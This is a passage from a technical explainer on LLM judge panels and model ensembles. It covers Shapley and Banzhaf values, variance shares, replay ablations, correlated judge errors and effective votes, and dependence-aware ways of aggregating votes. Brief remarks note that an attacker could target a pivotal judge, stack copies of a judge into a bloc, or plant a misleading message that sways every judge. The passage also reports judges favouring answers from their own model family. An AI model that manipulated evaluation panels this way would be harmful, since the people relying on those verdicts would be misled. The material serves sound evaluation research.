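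Three classifiers of which two are right make an easy check. The formula gives (3 + 1)/8 = 0.5 for each right classifier and −(3 − 1)/8 = −0.25 for the wrong one. By hand, a right classifier adds 1 when it stands alone, 0 when it joins the other right one, ½ when it joins the wrong one and ½ when it joins both, which averages 0.5. The wrong classifier adds nothing alone, takes away ½ when it joins either right one, and changes nothing when it joins both, which averages −0.25. (The Shapley values are 0.58, 0.58 and −0.17, and add up to 1, the value of the full ensemble.)

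These figures measure contribution to accuracy, not power over the outcome. Suppose instead that only one of the three classifiers is right, so the ensemble returns the wrong label. The right classifier still gets 0.5 and the wrong ones still get −0.25 each, although the wrong ones decided the label. Under majority voting, each of the three has a Banzhaf index of 0.5 in both cases. A designer can use contribution to accuracy to decide which model to drop, and power to judge which model an attacker would target.

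The treatment of the empty subset also matters for small panels, and it accounts for half of the 0.5 in the example. If an empty panel counted as a coin flip, worth ½, the three values would be 0.375, 0.375 and −0.375. With 50 classifiers, the difference is negligible except in lopsided votes, where the values are tiny. A right vote is worth about 0.11 when the 50 split 25–25 and about 0.000009 when they split 40–10. In a large ensemble, the measure therefore approximates a classifier's record on close votes, which are also where Shu found that replacing a judge's vote improves the result.

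With two classes, the calculation takes time proportional to the number of cases times the number of classifiers. With more classes, Sarpe and colleagues count subsets with polynomials. The time for Banzhaf values then also grows with the square of the number of classes, and the time for Shapley values grows with the cube of the number of classifiers. They tested the method on six standard datasets with a random forest of 50 trees, a boosted ensemble of 150 models and a mixed ensemble of 30. With two classes, it finished in under a second even on the largest datasets, where one sampling method took up to hundreds of seconds and another up to thousands. Shapley values for 150 models were slow to compute on the largest dataset with more than two classes.

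The resulting rankings differ from those of ordinary voting indices, but how much they differ varies widely between datasets. On the boosted ensemble, the rank correlation between one such index and the new Shapley values was below −0.3 on one dataset and above 0.8 on another. Keeping only the top-ranked classifiers often gave some of the most accurate smaller ensembles, but on one dataset it did no better than the much simpler method of ranking classifiers by their individual accuracy. In another test, 22 prompt templates for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, each cast a vote on what an image showed. The best selections used 17 templates or fewer, and choosing them by the new values matched or beat choosing them by accuracy. The method requires unweighted votes for a single label and cases with known answers, so it can't be used on unlabelled production logs.

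Contribution values are also useful when components do several jobs, because counting how often each component is picked leaves out its other contributions. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026), agents of different sizes propose strategies, judge one another's proposals and share a memory, and the system picks one agent to do the task. On coding tasks, an agent with 4 billion parameters had a fairly high Shapley value although the system seldom picked it, because it helped through its judgments and the shared memory.

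### Shares of variance in a summed score

When a system adds up scores, one can divide the variance of the total among the components. If the total is *S* = *w*₁*s*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ, the share of component *i* is

*w*ᵢ Cov(*s*ᵢ, *S*) / Var(*S*),

where the covariance, Cov, is positive if the component's scores tend to rise and fall with the total. The shares always add up to 1.

In the running example, judge A gives answers X, Y and Z scores of 10, 3 and 6, and judges B and C both give them 4, 6 and 5. The totals are 18, 15 and 16, which differ from their average by 1.67, −1.33 and −0.33. A's scores differ from A's average by 3.67, −3.33 and −0.33. Multiplying each of A's differences by the matching difference for the totals and adding the products gives 10.67. The squared differences of the totals add up to 4.67, so A's share is 10.67/4.67 = 2.29. B's scores differ from B's average by −1,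 1 and 0, so B's products add up to −3.00 and B's share is −0.64. C's share is the same because C's scores are the same as B's.

A's share can reach 229% because B and C oppose it. A's scores alone would spread the answers much further apart than the totals do, and B and C cancel most of that spread, which makes their shares negative. A negative share means that a judge was on the losing side, not that it had no influence or did harm. Together, B and C cut X's lead over Y from 7 points to 3, and slightly stronger scores from either could have changed the winner. After standardising, which makes Y the winner, the shares are −98% for A and 99% each for B and C.

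When shares fall this far outside the range from 0 to 1, reporting the judges' variances and correlations is safer than reporting percentages of influence. The shares are easier to interpret when the judges mostly agree, because each judge's scores then rise and fall with the total.

Variance shares also depend heavily on the cases in the log. A judge that gives every answer a 5 has a share of zero, even if a single 0 from it would have blocked an answer. If the log covers many questions, some of the variance comes from all answers scoring well on easy questions, which doesn't affect which answer wins. A study of which judge picks the winner should therefore first subtract each judge's average score for each question. Even then, differences between a judge's scores for answers that had no chance of winning count fully toward its share. Variance shares describe the total score, so a designer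 who cares about which answer wins or whether an answer passes has to test whether the judge's scores change that result.

### Why correlated votes mislead a power index

The Banzhaf index assumes that each component votes independently and is equally likely to vote either way, but real judges produce some combinations of votes more often than others.

*Influence in Weighted Committees* (2019) describes most power indices as the expected sensitivity of the result to one voter's behaviour, and attributes their differences to the probabilities they assign to the possible votes. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) counts the outcomes a voter can choose from, which is two when the voter is decisive and one otherwise. The expected number is therefore 1 plus the probability of being decisive. Calculating that probability requires a model of how the others vote.

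The Shapley-Shubik index, by contrast, gives a voter's probability of being pivotal when all voters share the same chance *p* of voting yes, and *p* is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Straffin showed this in 1977, according to *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* (2023). Under this model, if one voter likes an item, the others probably do too. In a majority vote among three voters, each is pivotal with probability ½ under the Banzhaf model and ⅓ under this one. The shared chance seems the better starting point for a panel of judges, since a good answer should raise every judge's probability of approving. But it still treats all judges as equally strict and every pair of judges as equally similar, which isn't true of real judges.

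Studies of human voting have found the coin-flip model badly wrong. *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power* (Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx, 2002) argues that power indices depend on statistical models of voting, even though they can look like pure mathematics. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) reports tests on American and European elections. Under the coin-flip model, a vote is about 10 times less likely to be decisive in an electorate 100 times larger, but in the data it is about 100 times less likely.

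Elections involve far more voters than a judge panel, so the logs of an online platform run by Germany's Pirate Party are a closer match. Members could hand their votes to other members, so voters' weights kept changing. In *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy*, Kling, Kunegis and colleagues (2015) used 499,009 votes on 6,517 proposals to compare the Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices with voters' measured power on each proposal. They counted a voter as having potential power if that voter's weight was enough to decide the proposal, given how everyone else had voted. Both indices understated this power for voters with large weights. The squared error was 1.32 for Banzhaf and 0.90 for Shapley-Shubik. An index that kept the shared chance *p*, but fitted it to the members' habit of approving about 71% of proposals, cut the error to 0.63. An index that accounted for that habit but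 treated voters as independent had a larger error, 2.22, so accounting for the dependence between voters mattered more than accounting for their approval rate.

Kling and colleagues also used the same logs to compare the power voters had with the power they used, by removing each voter's votes and checking whether the result changed. On average, powerful voters reversed results only about a third as often as they could have, because they usually voted with the majority. An index cannot measure this because it doesn't account for what anyone votes for.

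The votes of AI models can be completely dependent on each other. Suppose judges B and C are two copies of one model and always agree, while A disagrees with them on 30% of cases. The Banzhaf index is 0.5 for each of the three. In the logs, A is never pivotal, and B and C are each pivotal on 30% of cases. Even these observed rates understate the shared model's influence, because an update that changes its verdict changes both votes, and those two votes always outvote A. It makes sense to treat the two copies as one component with two of the three votes, which makes it a dictator. *Voting Power of Teams Working Together* (Zwillinger, 2013) extends the Banzhaf index to teams whose votes are correlated but not identical, though a designer would still have to estimate how closely each team's members vote together.

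### Replacing one component in logged cases

A designer with logs can measure how much a component decides by replacing its output in each logged case, keeping the other components' outputs as they were, and rerunning the real aggregation code, including its gates, tie rule and handling of missing votes. The measure is the share of cases in which the result changes. This method doesn't require assuming a model of how the components vote, and correlations between them aren't a problem because the other votes are the ones the models actually cast.

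*Office Comprehension Benchmark* provides data for this kind of measurement. When one of its three judges is absent, the other two can tie, as mentioned earlier, on whether an answer makes a point that experts expect it to make. The missing judge's vote would decide each tied point.

| Judge | Points it passes | Pivotal | In the minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 53.6% | 22.0% | about 2% |
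| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.5% | 14.0% | about 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.7% | 11.1% | about 12% |

The minority rates can be calculated from the pivotal rates, because the judge on the losing side of a 2–1 vote disagrees with both of the others. Each judge has one vote and a Banzhaf index of 0.5, but GPT-5.4 is pivotal twice as often as Gemini. All three are pivotal much less often than either standard index predicts, because the panel is unanimous on roughly 76% of the points.

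GPT-5.4 is influential because it is stricter than Claude and more lenient than Gemini. Claude fails 36.5% of the points, and the share that Claude and Gemini both fail is also 36.5%, so Gemini fails practically every point that Claude fails, plus others. When the two disagree, Claude has nearly always passed a point that Gemini failed, and GPT-5.4's verdict decides the result. This influence depends on the other judges. If a developer replaced Claude with a judge stricter than Gemini, Gemini would be in the middle and would probably take over GPT-5.4's role, even with its own verdicts unchanged.

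These figures also show that a model can agree with the panel far more often than it determines the result. Using GPT-5.4 alone would have given the panel's verdict on about 98% of the points. But reversing all its verdicts would change only 22.0% of the results, because Claude and Gemini agree on the rest and would outvote it.

*Office Comprehension Benchmark* uses the ablation to justify keeping all three judges, because every pair leaves some points undecided and the pairs' agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement) ranges from 0.58 to 0.77. The ablation shows that each judge sometimes casts the deciding vote, but not that those votes are correct, since it compares the judges only with each other.

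The test measures different things depending on which output is substituted. Reversing a verdict, as in the table, shows how often a component could have decided the result. Substituting a blank output shows what happens if a call fails. Substituting another model's output shows the effect of changing suppliers, which is usually smaller than the effect of a reversal because the new model will often agree with the old one. Running the same model again gives a baseline. If rerunning a judge changes 3% of results, a 4% change after replacing it is little evidence that the replacement made a difference.

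Dropping a judge is therefore no substitute for replacing it. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) has four AI judges each rate the difficulty of a submission and takes the median. Dropping one judge changed the outcome in 3.8% of 1,511 trials. In a separate set-up with a single judge, replacing the model changed the outcome for 7.9% of 378 submissions. The two rates aren't directly comparable, as the paper notes, so they don't show that the panel halves the influence of any one model. Dropping one judge of four is a smaller change than replacing the only judge, and it reuses old rulings, so it leaves out the noise of a fresh run. The right test would replace one panel member with a fifth model, which the study did not do. As with recusals, dropping a judge can also change the combining rule.

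Replacing several judges at once can matter more. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compare pairs of answers in 9,312 judgments. Each family favoured its own models' answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points after a correction for quality. Changing the panel's composition altered 18.5% of the outcomes compared with a panel balanced across the families. A replacement test must keep everything else the same, including the order of the answers. Swapping the order reversed the verdict in 55.4% of cases, so a researcher who changed the judge and the order together could easily mistake the effect of the order for the influence of the judge.

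Replay holds the other outputs fixed, which is reasonable for judges that work separately but not for agents that read one another's messages. For those agents, one also has to rerun every later step. Logs also don't cover situations that haven't come up yet, such as a judge that starts to fail after an update, so a full audit of logged votes needs a power index as well, to check what the rule would allow.

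The same replay can also measure accuracy if the cases have labels. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* removed each of its nine judges in turn, and accuracy rose after six of the nine removals. The largest reported gain, 1.3 percentage points, came from removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors often coincided with those of Claude and GPT-4o. No removal changed the number of effective votes by more than 0.13, where effective votes are the number of independent judges that would carry as much information as the panel.

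## Majority votes among LLM judges whose errors overlap

The case for a panel of judges rests on the Condorcet jury theorem. In its exact form, the theorem covers an odd number of judges that answer a yes-or-no question, are each right with the same probability *p*, and err independently. If *p* is above one half, the majority's accuracy rises towards 100% as the panel grows. With *p* = 0.7, three judges reach 78.4%, five reach 83.7% and nine reach 90.1%. If *p* is below one half, larger panels do worse.

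Judges are independent if, once we know the right answer, learning that one is wrong doesn't change the probability that another is wrong. Few real panels meet this condition. A panel of nine copies of a model that is right 70% of the time is still right only 70% of the time. Even unrelated judges are not fully independent, because some questions are hard for all of them.

In early 2024, developers who wanted a model to grade other models' answers mostly used a single large one, GPT-4. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed a Panel of LLM Evaluators instead, made up of three smaller models from different companies: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. The panel agreed with human graders more than GPT-4 did on three sets of factual questions. Its agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) was 0.763 against GPT-4's 0.627 on the first set, 0.906 against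 0.841 on the second, and 0.867 against 0.830 on the third. The panel also cost less than a seventh as much to run. Some of the gap was due to GPT-4's prompt, because telling it not to overthink raised its lowest score from 0.627 to 0.725.

The panel's lead over its own best member was much smaller. It won by 0.014 and 0.004 on two of the sets and lost by 0.006 on the third. A better argument for this panel than its accuracy is that a developer without human labels would not have known which member to pick, because Haiku was best on two sets and Command R on the other.

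### Blocs of agreeing judges

If three judges on a five-judge panel always give the same verdict, and each judge has one vote, that verdict always wins the majority vote. In voting-power terms, the three together are a dictator and the other two are dummies, whose votes never change the result. The configuration still lists each judge at 20%, and a power index gives all five the same value.

When three judges on a panel of five always vote together, the other two cannot change the result. If the three are right on 70% of cases and the other two are each independently right on 80%, the panel is right on 70%. Counting the three as a single vote would raise that to 86.4%, because the two more accurate judges could then outvote them.

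Partial agreement shifts influence in the same direction. Suppose all five judges are right 70% of the time. The three judges in the bloc share a single verdict on half of the cases and judge independently on the other half. Each of the two outsiders is then pivotal on 13.2% of cases, and each bloc member on 23.7%. If all five always judged independently, each would be pivotal on 26.5%.

Blocs of judges can arise from shared training data or similar prompts. Someone can also create a bloc on purpose by adding copies of a judge. A misleading message that every judge reads can make the whole panel vote as a bloc.

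### Nine judges and about two effective votes

The most detailed measurement of error overlap in a judge panel comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, which Guneet Kohli of Apple published in May 2026. The nine judges, from seven model families, were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

In two of the datasets, MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, it picks the better of two explanations for what happened between two events. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their most common answer counted as correct. Kohli drew 1,000 items from each dataset, split equally among items with high, moderate and low agreement among the labellers.

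Kohli scored each judge's answers 1 if wrong and 0 if right, then calculated the correlation between these scores for all 36 pairs of judges. On MNLI, the correlations ranged from 0.161 to 0.603, with a mean of 0.391.

A formula from survey statistics turns this mean into a number of effective votes. The average of *k* independent votes has a variance *k* times smaller than that of one vote. If each pair of votes has a correlation of *r*, the variance is smaller only by a factor of

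*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*),

and this factor is the number of effective votes. With nine judges and a mean correlation of 0.391, it is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18. Adding judges of the same kind hardly helps. Five of the nine already give 1.96 effective votes on average, and an unlimited number would give 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

To estimate how much the overlap reduces accuracy, Kohli also simulated judges that make the same kinds of mistakes at the same rates on easy, medium and hard items, but make them independently. The table includes a fourth test, RewardBench, in which judges pick the better of two chatbot answers.

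| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Majority of nine | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Simulated independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| Shortfall of the majority (points) | 22.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 | 6.8 |

On MNLI, the panel's accuracy is 22 points below the 94.0% simulated for independent judges. (The simulated figure is higher than the roughly 87% that the theorem gives for nine such judges on a yes-or-no question because MNLI has three labels, so wrong votes can split between two of them.) The judges tend to make mistakes on the same items. All nine were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If judges with these error rates were independent, all nine would be right on about 29 items and wrong on fewer than one.

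The majority beat the best single judge only on MNLI, by 0.2 points, and lost to it by 6.5 points on SNLI. Picking the best of nine judges after seeing the results slightly inflates that judge's score, but with 1,000 items this is very unlikely to explain the whole 6.5-point gap. The panel of Verga and colleagues compared better with its best member, perhaps because its members were more evenly matched.

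The judges' errors overlap partly because some items are hard for all of them. Kohli attributes only 6.8% of the MNLI shortfall to this shared difficulty, or 13.5% when sorting the items into ten levels of difficulty instead of three, but the study's human labels suggest that the items matter more than this. Ten labels drawn at random from the hundred human labels are worth only 5.79 effective votes on MNLI, 4.78 on SNLI and 4.03 on AlphaNLI. Labels drawn this way have only the item in common, so a panel could never have reached nine effective votes on these items. By the same formula, nine human labels on MNLI would give about 5.5 effective votes. The models give 2.18, well under half of that, so they still have a large overlap that the items don't explain.

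Ambiguous items can't be the main cause of the overlap, because the judges had only 2.67 effective votes even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. Some of the shared mistakes are debatable, though, since no label had the support of half the people on 22 of the 51 items that every judge got wrong.

Rewording the question, reversing the order of the labels or making the outputs more random made little difference, leaving between 2.15 and 2.18 effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the number of effective votes to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

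Choosing judges from different companies, the usual precaution, did not help much either. The two pairs from the same company had correlations of 0.437 and 0.435, only slightly above the average of 0.389 for pairs from different companies. The three most correlated pairs were Claude with Gemini, GPT-4o with Claude, and Mistral with DeepSeek, all from different companies. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the remaining seven had 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the full panel of nine had. A designer therefore has to look for blocs in the judges' recorded errors, because knowing which company made each judge is a poor guide to which judges err together.

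But the number of effective votes does not show which judges decide the verdict. For the five-judge panel with a bloc of three, the mean correlation is 0.3 if the other judges are independent, and the formula gives 2.27 effective votes. The bloc always determines the majority verdict, though, so the verdict reflects only one judge's opinion. The formula describes an average of the votes, which the two judges outside the bloc still influence, whereas their votes can have no effect on a majority verdict.

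### Why better weights closed so little of the gap

Kohli tested whether better ways of combining the same votes could close the gap. The Dawid-Skene method estimates each judge's error rates and the correct labels together, from the votes alone. It closed 10.5% of the gap on AlphaNLI but did worse than a plain majority on MNLI, 70.7% against 72.0%. Weighting each judge by its accuracy on other items made almost no difference. A third method, which chose weights to cancel out correlated errors, closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%. Kohli sets this last method aside as unstable and concludes that better weighting closes at most 11% of the gap and that the bottleneck is the inputs, not the algorithm.

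Weighting the votes by accuracy could hardly have changed the results more, because the judges' accuracies on MNLI ranged only from 64.4% to 71.8%. If those figures are the weights, the four best judges have a combined weight of 2.78 and the other five have 3.30. Any five judges therefore outvote any four, and the weights affect the result only when a plain count would be tied. Ties occurred on 11 of the 1,000 items, so a gain of 0.2 points is about what one would expect.

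Following the best judge is also a weighting, with all the weight on one judge. It closes 46% of the gap on SNLI, 33% on AlphaNLI and 41% on RewardBench. Finding that judge requires labelled cases, but so does calculating the accuracy weights. The 11% therefore reflects the methods Kohli judged stable much more than a limit on what anyone can get from these nine sets of votes.

### Larger panels and better-chosen ones

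In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (September 2026), Li, Yu and Li repeated the measurement with 32 judges, most of them newer than Kohli's, from ten companies. On the same three datasets, they found 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 effective votes. They used more and better judges than Kohli, but the judges' errors overlapped as much as before.

Li and colleagues also measured how well the panel reproduces human disagreement. If 60% of people choose one label and 30% another, a good panel would split the same way. On MNLI, the 32 judges matched the hundred people's split as closely as 2.3 randomly chosen people would. The figures for SNLI and AlphaNLI were 3.8 and 3.4. They estimate that unlimited similar judges would raise the three figures only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

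A third measure, which counts how many distinct patterns the judges' errors follow, gave higher values of 4.2, 6.5 and 6.5. The measures differ because a panel can be wrong in several ways and still be wrong on average. Anyone who reports that a panel is worth some number of judges therefore needs to say for what purpose.

The choice of members mattered more than their number. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and tried every way of replacing one or two of them, on the three datasets and on a set of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The best swaps raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.7 percentage points. In a second search, they considered only panels that were more accurate than the original and chose those with the most varied errors. These swaps replaced judges ranked between 1st and 6th in individual accuracy with judges ranked between 15th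 and 32nd, and raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points.

This is consistent with how blocs work in a majority vote. When several strong judges make the same mistakes, replacing one of them with a weaker judge that makes different mistakes can leave the others without a majority. The gains are probably overestimated, because the researchers chose the panels using the same items they scored them on, and with thousands of candidate panels, some will score well by chance.

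### Modelling the dependence between judges

One can also keep the same judges and change the rule to account for their dependence. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) uses the Ising model, which physicists use for magnets. The model gives each judge a tendency to vote yes, and each pair of judges a tendency to vote yes together or to avoid doing so. These tendencies may depend on whether the correct label is yes or no.

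If *J*ᵢ is 1 when judge *i* votes yes and 0 when it votes no, the best rule under this model answers yes when

*b* + Σ *a*ᵢ *J*ᵢ + Σ *b*ᵢⱼ *J*ᵢ *J*ⱼ ≥ 0,

where the second sum runs over all pairs of judges. The coefficient *b*ᵢⱼ is the difference between the pair's tendency when the label is yes and when it is no. If the pairs behave the same way under both labels, the second sum vanishes and an ordinary weighted vote is best. Otherwise the rule also has to consider who agrees with whom. A fitting procedure estimates the coefficients from unlabelled votes, by alternately guessing the labels and updating the model.

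Balasubramanian and colleagues give an example with three judges in which ignoring the dependence between their votes reverses the best verdict. Judges 1 and 3 tend to vote yes together, and judge 2 tends to vote no when either of them votes yes. Both labels are equally likely beforehand. On one item, judge 1 votes no and judges 2 and 3 vote yes.

| How often this combination of votes occurs | Correct label is no | Correct label is yes |
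|---|---|---|
| In the true model | 0.48% | 0.02% |
| If the judges were independent | 0.23% | 7.0% |

Under the true model, "no" is the better answer, with a 96% probability of being correct. A rule that uses the exact rate at which each judge votes "yes" under each label, but treats the judges as independent, answers "yes" and assigns it a probability of 97%. The rule doesn't account for the fact that judges 2 and 3 almost never both vote "yes" when the correct label is "yes".

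The example is extreme. Judges 1 and 3 vote yes far more often when the correct label is no, so their yes votes are evidence for no, and this combination of votes is rare. Over all eight combinations, the rule that assumes independence is right 83.8% of the time and the best rule 86.2%, so the reversal lowers overall accuracy by about 2.4 percentage points.

Another of their results concerns many judges that each vote yes half the time, whatever the correct label, so that no single vote carries any information. The judges tend to vote the same way, whether yes or no, when the correct label is yes, and their votes scatter when it is no. A weighted vote is useless here, but a rule based only on how lopsided the vote is, in either direction, becomes almost always right as the panel grows. The formula for effective votes treats every correlation as lost information, which is wrong when the correlation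 depends on the correct label.

Balasubramanian and colleagues tested their full model on real data with six judges, including three of Kohli's. It was right 90% of the time on whether a passage answers a question, compared with 80% for a plain majority vote. The figures were 79% and 69% on whether a comment is toxic, and 68% and 60% on whether a summary is accurate. The simpler version of the model, in which pairs of judges behave the same way under both labels, scored between the two.

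*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) looks for hidden causes that affect several judges' scores at once, such as a bias toward long answers. It uses how the judges' scores vary together to separate direct links between particular judges from factors that all of them share. It treats the strongest shared factor as quality and the others as biases, and weights the judges accordingly. A second version, for yes-or-no labels and preferences, uses how groups of three judges vary together.

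The tests covered 11 to 20 open models with at most 14 billion parameters on 12 datasets. The largest reduction in error was 26.8% compared with a majority vote over numerical scores, a crude rule that discards most of the information in the scores. Compared with a simple average on the same dataset, the reduction was about 9%. On one set of human preferences, the second version was right 69.5% of the time and the first only 54.3%, well below the 62.6% of a plain majority vote.

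The weak point is the step that identifies quality. If every judge is swayed by length more than by merit, the strongest shared factor is length. Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, prove that judges' scores cannot settle this by themselves. In a model with one factor for quality and one for bias, one can mix the two factors in any proportion and get exactly the same distribution of scores. More data doesn't help, so the missing information has to come from somewhere else. (*CARE*, of which both are also authors, suggests a small set of human ratings as one option.)

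Shin and Sala use an experiment to detect bias in the judges' scores. Their method changes the formatting, length or order of some answers but not their content, and has the same judges score both versions. Any change in score must then come from bias or noise. The method dampens the scoring patterns that change most between versions, and gives less weight to the judges that show them. It needs only 32 pairs of originals and rewrites for each type of change, plus some labelled cases to tune its settings.

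On 12 datasets, the method's average error on numerical scores was 7.4% lower than the strongest rival's, and its accuracy on the rest was 2.2 percentage points higher. The largest gains were 26.8% on Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops and 5.3 points on a set of chatbot answers. It lost to *CARE* on toxic comments, 73.9% to 74.7%. The rewrites must leave the quality of an answer unchanged, but nobody can fully guarantee that. For instance, shortening an answer may improve it.

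### Why these results look better than Kohli's

These three studies report gains of several points, while Kohli found almost none. Differences in the judges, the tasks and the baselines could explain this.

The judges are probably not the main reason. All three studies include comments from Civil Comments that people had rated for toxicity, although each study drew its own sample.

| | Judges | Majority vote | Best rule that ignores dependence | Best rule that models it |
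|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balasubramanian and colleagues | 6, mostly large | 69% | 72% | 79% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 11–20 small | 69.1% | 73.9% | 77.8% |
| Shin and Sala | 20 small | 70.2% | 71.6% | 74.7% |

Panels of large models and panels of small models start from nearly the same accuracy, and both gain from a better rule. The task seems to matter more than model size. Judges may all use a different threshold for "toxic" than the public does, and a method can correct this by shifting the threshold or discounting the shared habit. But when nine judges misread the same pair of sentences, there is no general habit to correct. Part of the gain in the table also doesn't come from correcting for overlap. In Zhao and colleagues' results, rules that only estimate how reliable each judge is account for more than half of the improvement.

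The studies differ most in their baselines. Kohli compares a method with a hypothetical panel of independent judges and with the best real judge, while the other studies mainly compare their methods with other ways of combining the same votes. On SNLI, a method could improve on the majority vote by six points and still be worse than the best single judge. It is therefore still unknown whether modelling dependence beats that judge, and nobody has yet tested this by running these methods on Kohli's votes.

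### What one replaced vote can change

An effective-vote count is an average over all cases, so it can hide the cases that matter. Shu showed this in August 2026, in the same study of code-judging panels that produced the tied-vote results described earlier. Seven models each wrote one solution to each of 463 programming problems, for a total of 3,241. A solution counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem. Seven other models, from seven companies, each judged whether the solutions were correct without running the code. Shu then replaced one judge's vote with the result of running a fifth of the problem's tests.

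Suppose the number of judges, *k*, is odd and *s* of them vote "correct". Replacing one vote changes *s* by at most 1, so it can flip the verdict only if *s* starts at (*k* − 1)/2 or (*k* + 1)/2. With seven judges, that means a 4–3 vote in either direction. If the vote is 5–2, replacing a single judge cannot change the verdict, however good the new source is.

The proof shows where a change is possible, but not whether it will be an improvement. Shu measured that by averaging over every choice of which judge to replace.

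| | Gain on one-vote margins (points) | Gain elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Seven judges | 11.2 | 0 |
| Nine judges, same solutions | 10.4 | 0 |
| Seven judges, harder problems | 23.3 | 0 |

Every possible panel of three or five judges from the original seven showed the same pattern, with gains of 6.5 to 16.1 points. On the main set, 16.2% of the votes were 4–3, so a gain of 11.2 points on those votes came to 1.8 points overall, from 82.4% to 84.3%.

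The number of effective votes was 2.61 before the replacement and 2.57 after it, a difference within the margin of error. The test results correlated with the judges about as much (0.31) as the judges did with one another (0.28). Someone who looked only at effective votes would have concluded that running the tests added nothing.

This limits what a designer can conclude from Kohli's average. Because the nine judges supply only two effective votes, there is good reason not to add a tenth similar judge, but the average does not show which cases another source of evidence could correct. Kohli's MNLI results also include such cases. On the 116 items where the nine judges split 5–4 between two labels, the majority was right only 46.6% of the time, and one changed vote could have reversed any of these verdicts.

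It also matters whose vote the new evidence replaces. On a 4–3 vote, replacing one of the three judges in the minority can't change the verdict. Shu therefore tried a rule that always replaces a judge in the majority, and overall accuracy rose to 85.6%. Under this rule the tests decide every 4–3 case by themselves. Accuracy on those cases equals the accuracy of the tests there, 81.7%, compared with 62.1% for the judges. A system can skip the tests on all other votes without changing a single verdict, which is useful when the extra check is expensive. (Here it isn't, as running the tests took 49 milliseconds and a judge's verdict almost six seconds.)

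Replacing one judge with a perfect source of evidence could correct at most 199 of the panel's 569 errors, raising accuracy to 88.6%. The other 370 errors were on votes with a margin of three or more, which a single judge can't reverse. The panel also rejected correct solutions more often on close votes, at 33.7% compared with 7.5% on the rest. Judges that share a standard can vote as a bloc even if their reasoning has little else in common. Four of the seven judges rejected at least 29% of all solutions, although only 19.6% were faulty, and four votes are enough to reject.

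Shu's tests were an unusually favourable source of evidence. They were a subset of the tests that defined the correct answer, so they could miss a fault but never reject a correct solution. The experiment also does not show that the gain came from independence. The tests gained 11.2 points on the close votes, while a source that Shu simulated with the same accuracy but random errors gained 14.6. The real tests gained less because they were also less reliable on the solutions that divided the judges.

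The best single judge was right 87.2% of the time and the tests alone 87.6%, both more often than any version of the panel. Checking close votes makes sense mainly for a designer who has to keep a panel, for example because an audit requires verdicts from several providers.

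## Averaging judges' scores: means, medians and learned weights

When judges give scores instead of votes, most developers combine the scores by taking the mean. An equally weighted mean gives more influence to a judge that uses more of the scale, as the earlier example with judge A showed. If three judges score independently and one judge's scores have twice the standard deviation of the others', that judge supplies two thirds of the variance in the mean. A judge that is usually sensible but occasionally far off has ordinary influence on most cases and very large influence on the few it gets badly wrong.

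A judge that is equally harsh on every answer, for example by taking two points off each, doesn't change their ranking. Its harshness matters when answers have to reach a pass mark, or when the judge scores only some of them.

### When one of three judges fails

Suppose three judges score an answer from 0 to 10 for accuracy and for clarity, but Judge 3's output is cut off. The software can't read Judge 3's scores, so it records both as 0.

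| Accuracy, clarity | All three judges work | Judge 3 fails |
|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 8, 5 | 8, 5 |
| Judge 2 | 7, 7 | 7, 7 |
| Judge 3 | 9, 6 | 0, 0 |
| Mean | 8, 6 | 5, 4 |
| Trimmed mean | 8.5, 5.5 | 7.5, 6 |
| Median by criterion | 8, 6 | 7, 5 |
| Geometric median | 8.2, 5.8 | 7.2, 5.3 |

The mean falls by 3 points for accuracy and 2 for clarity.

A *trimmed mean* drops some extreme scores and averages the rest. The version in the table drops the judge whose pair of scores is farthest from the mean. After the failure it returns 7.5 and 6, exactly what the panel would have given if the software had recorded Judge 3's scores as missing. But the designer has to decide in advance how many judges to drop. When all three work, the same rule drops Judge 2 for no good reason. (For single scores, a trimmed mean usually drops the highest and the lowest, which with three judges leaves only the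 median.)

The *median by criterion* takes the middle score for each criterion separately. Once Judge 3 has failed, its zeros are the lowest scores, so the median is the lower of the other two judges' scores. This makes the panel stricter, and no judge gave the resulting pair of scores, 7 and 5.

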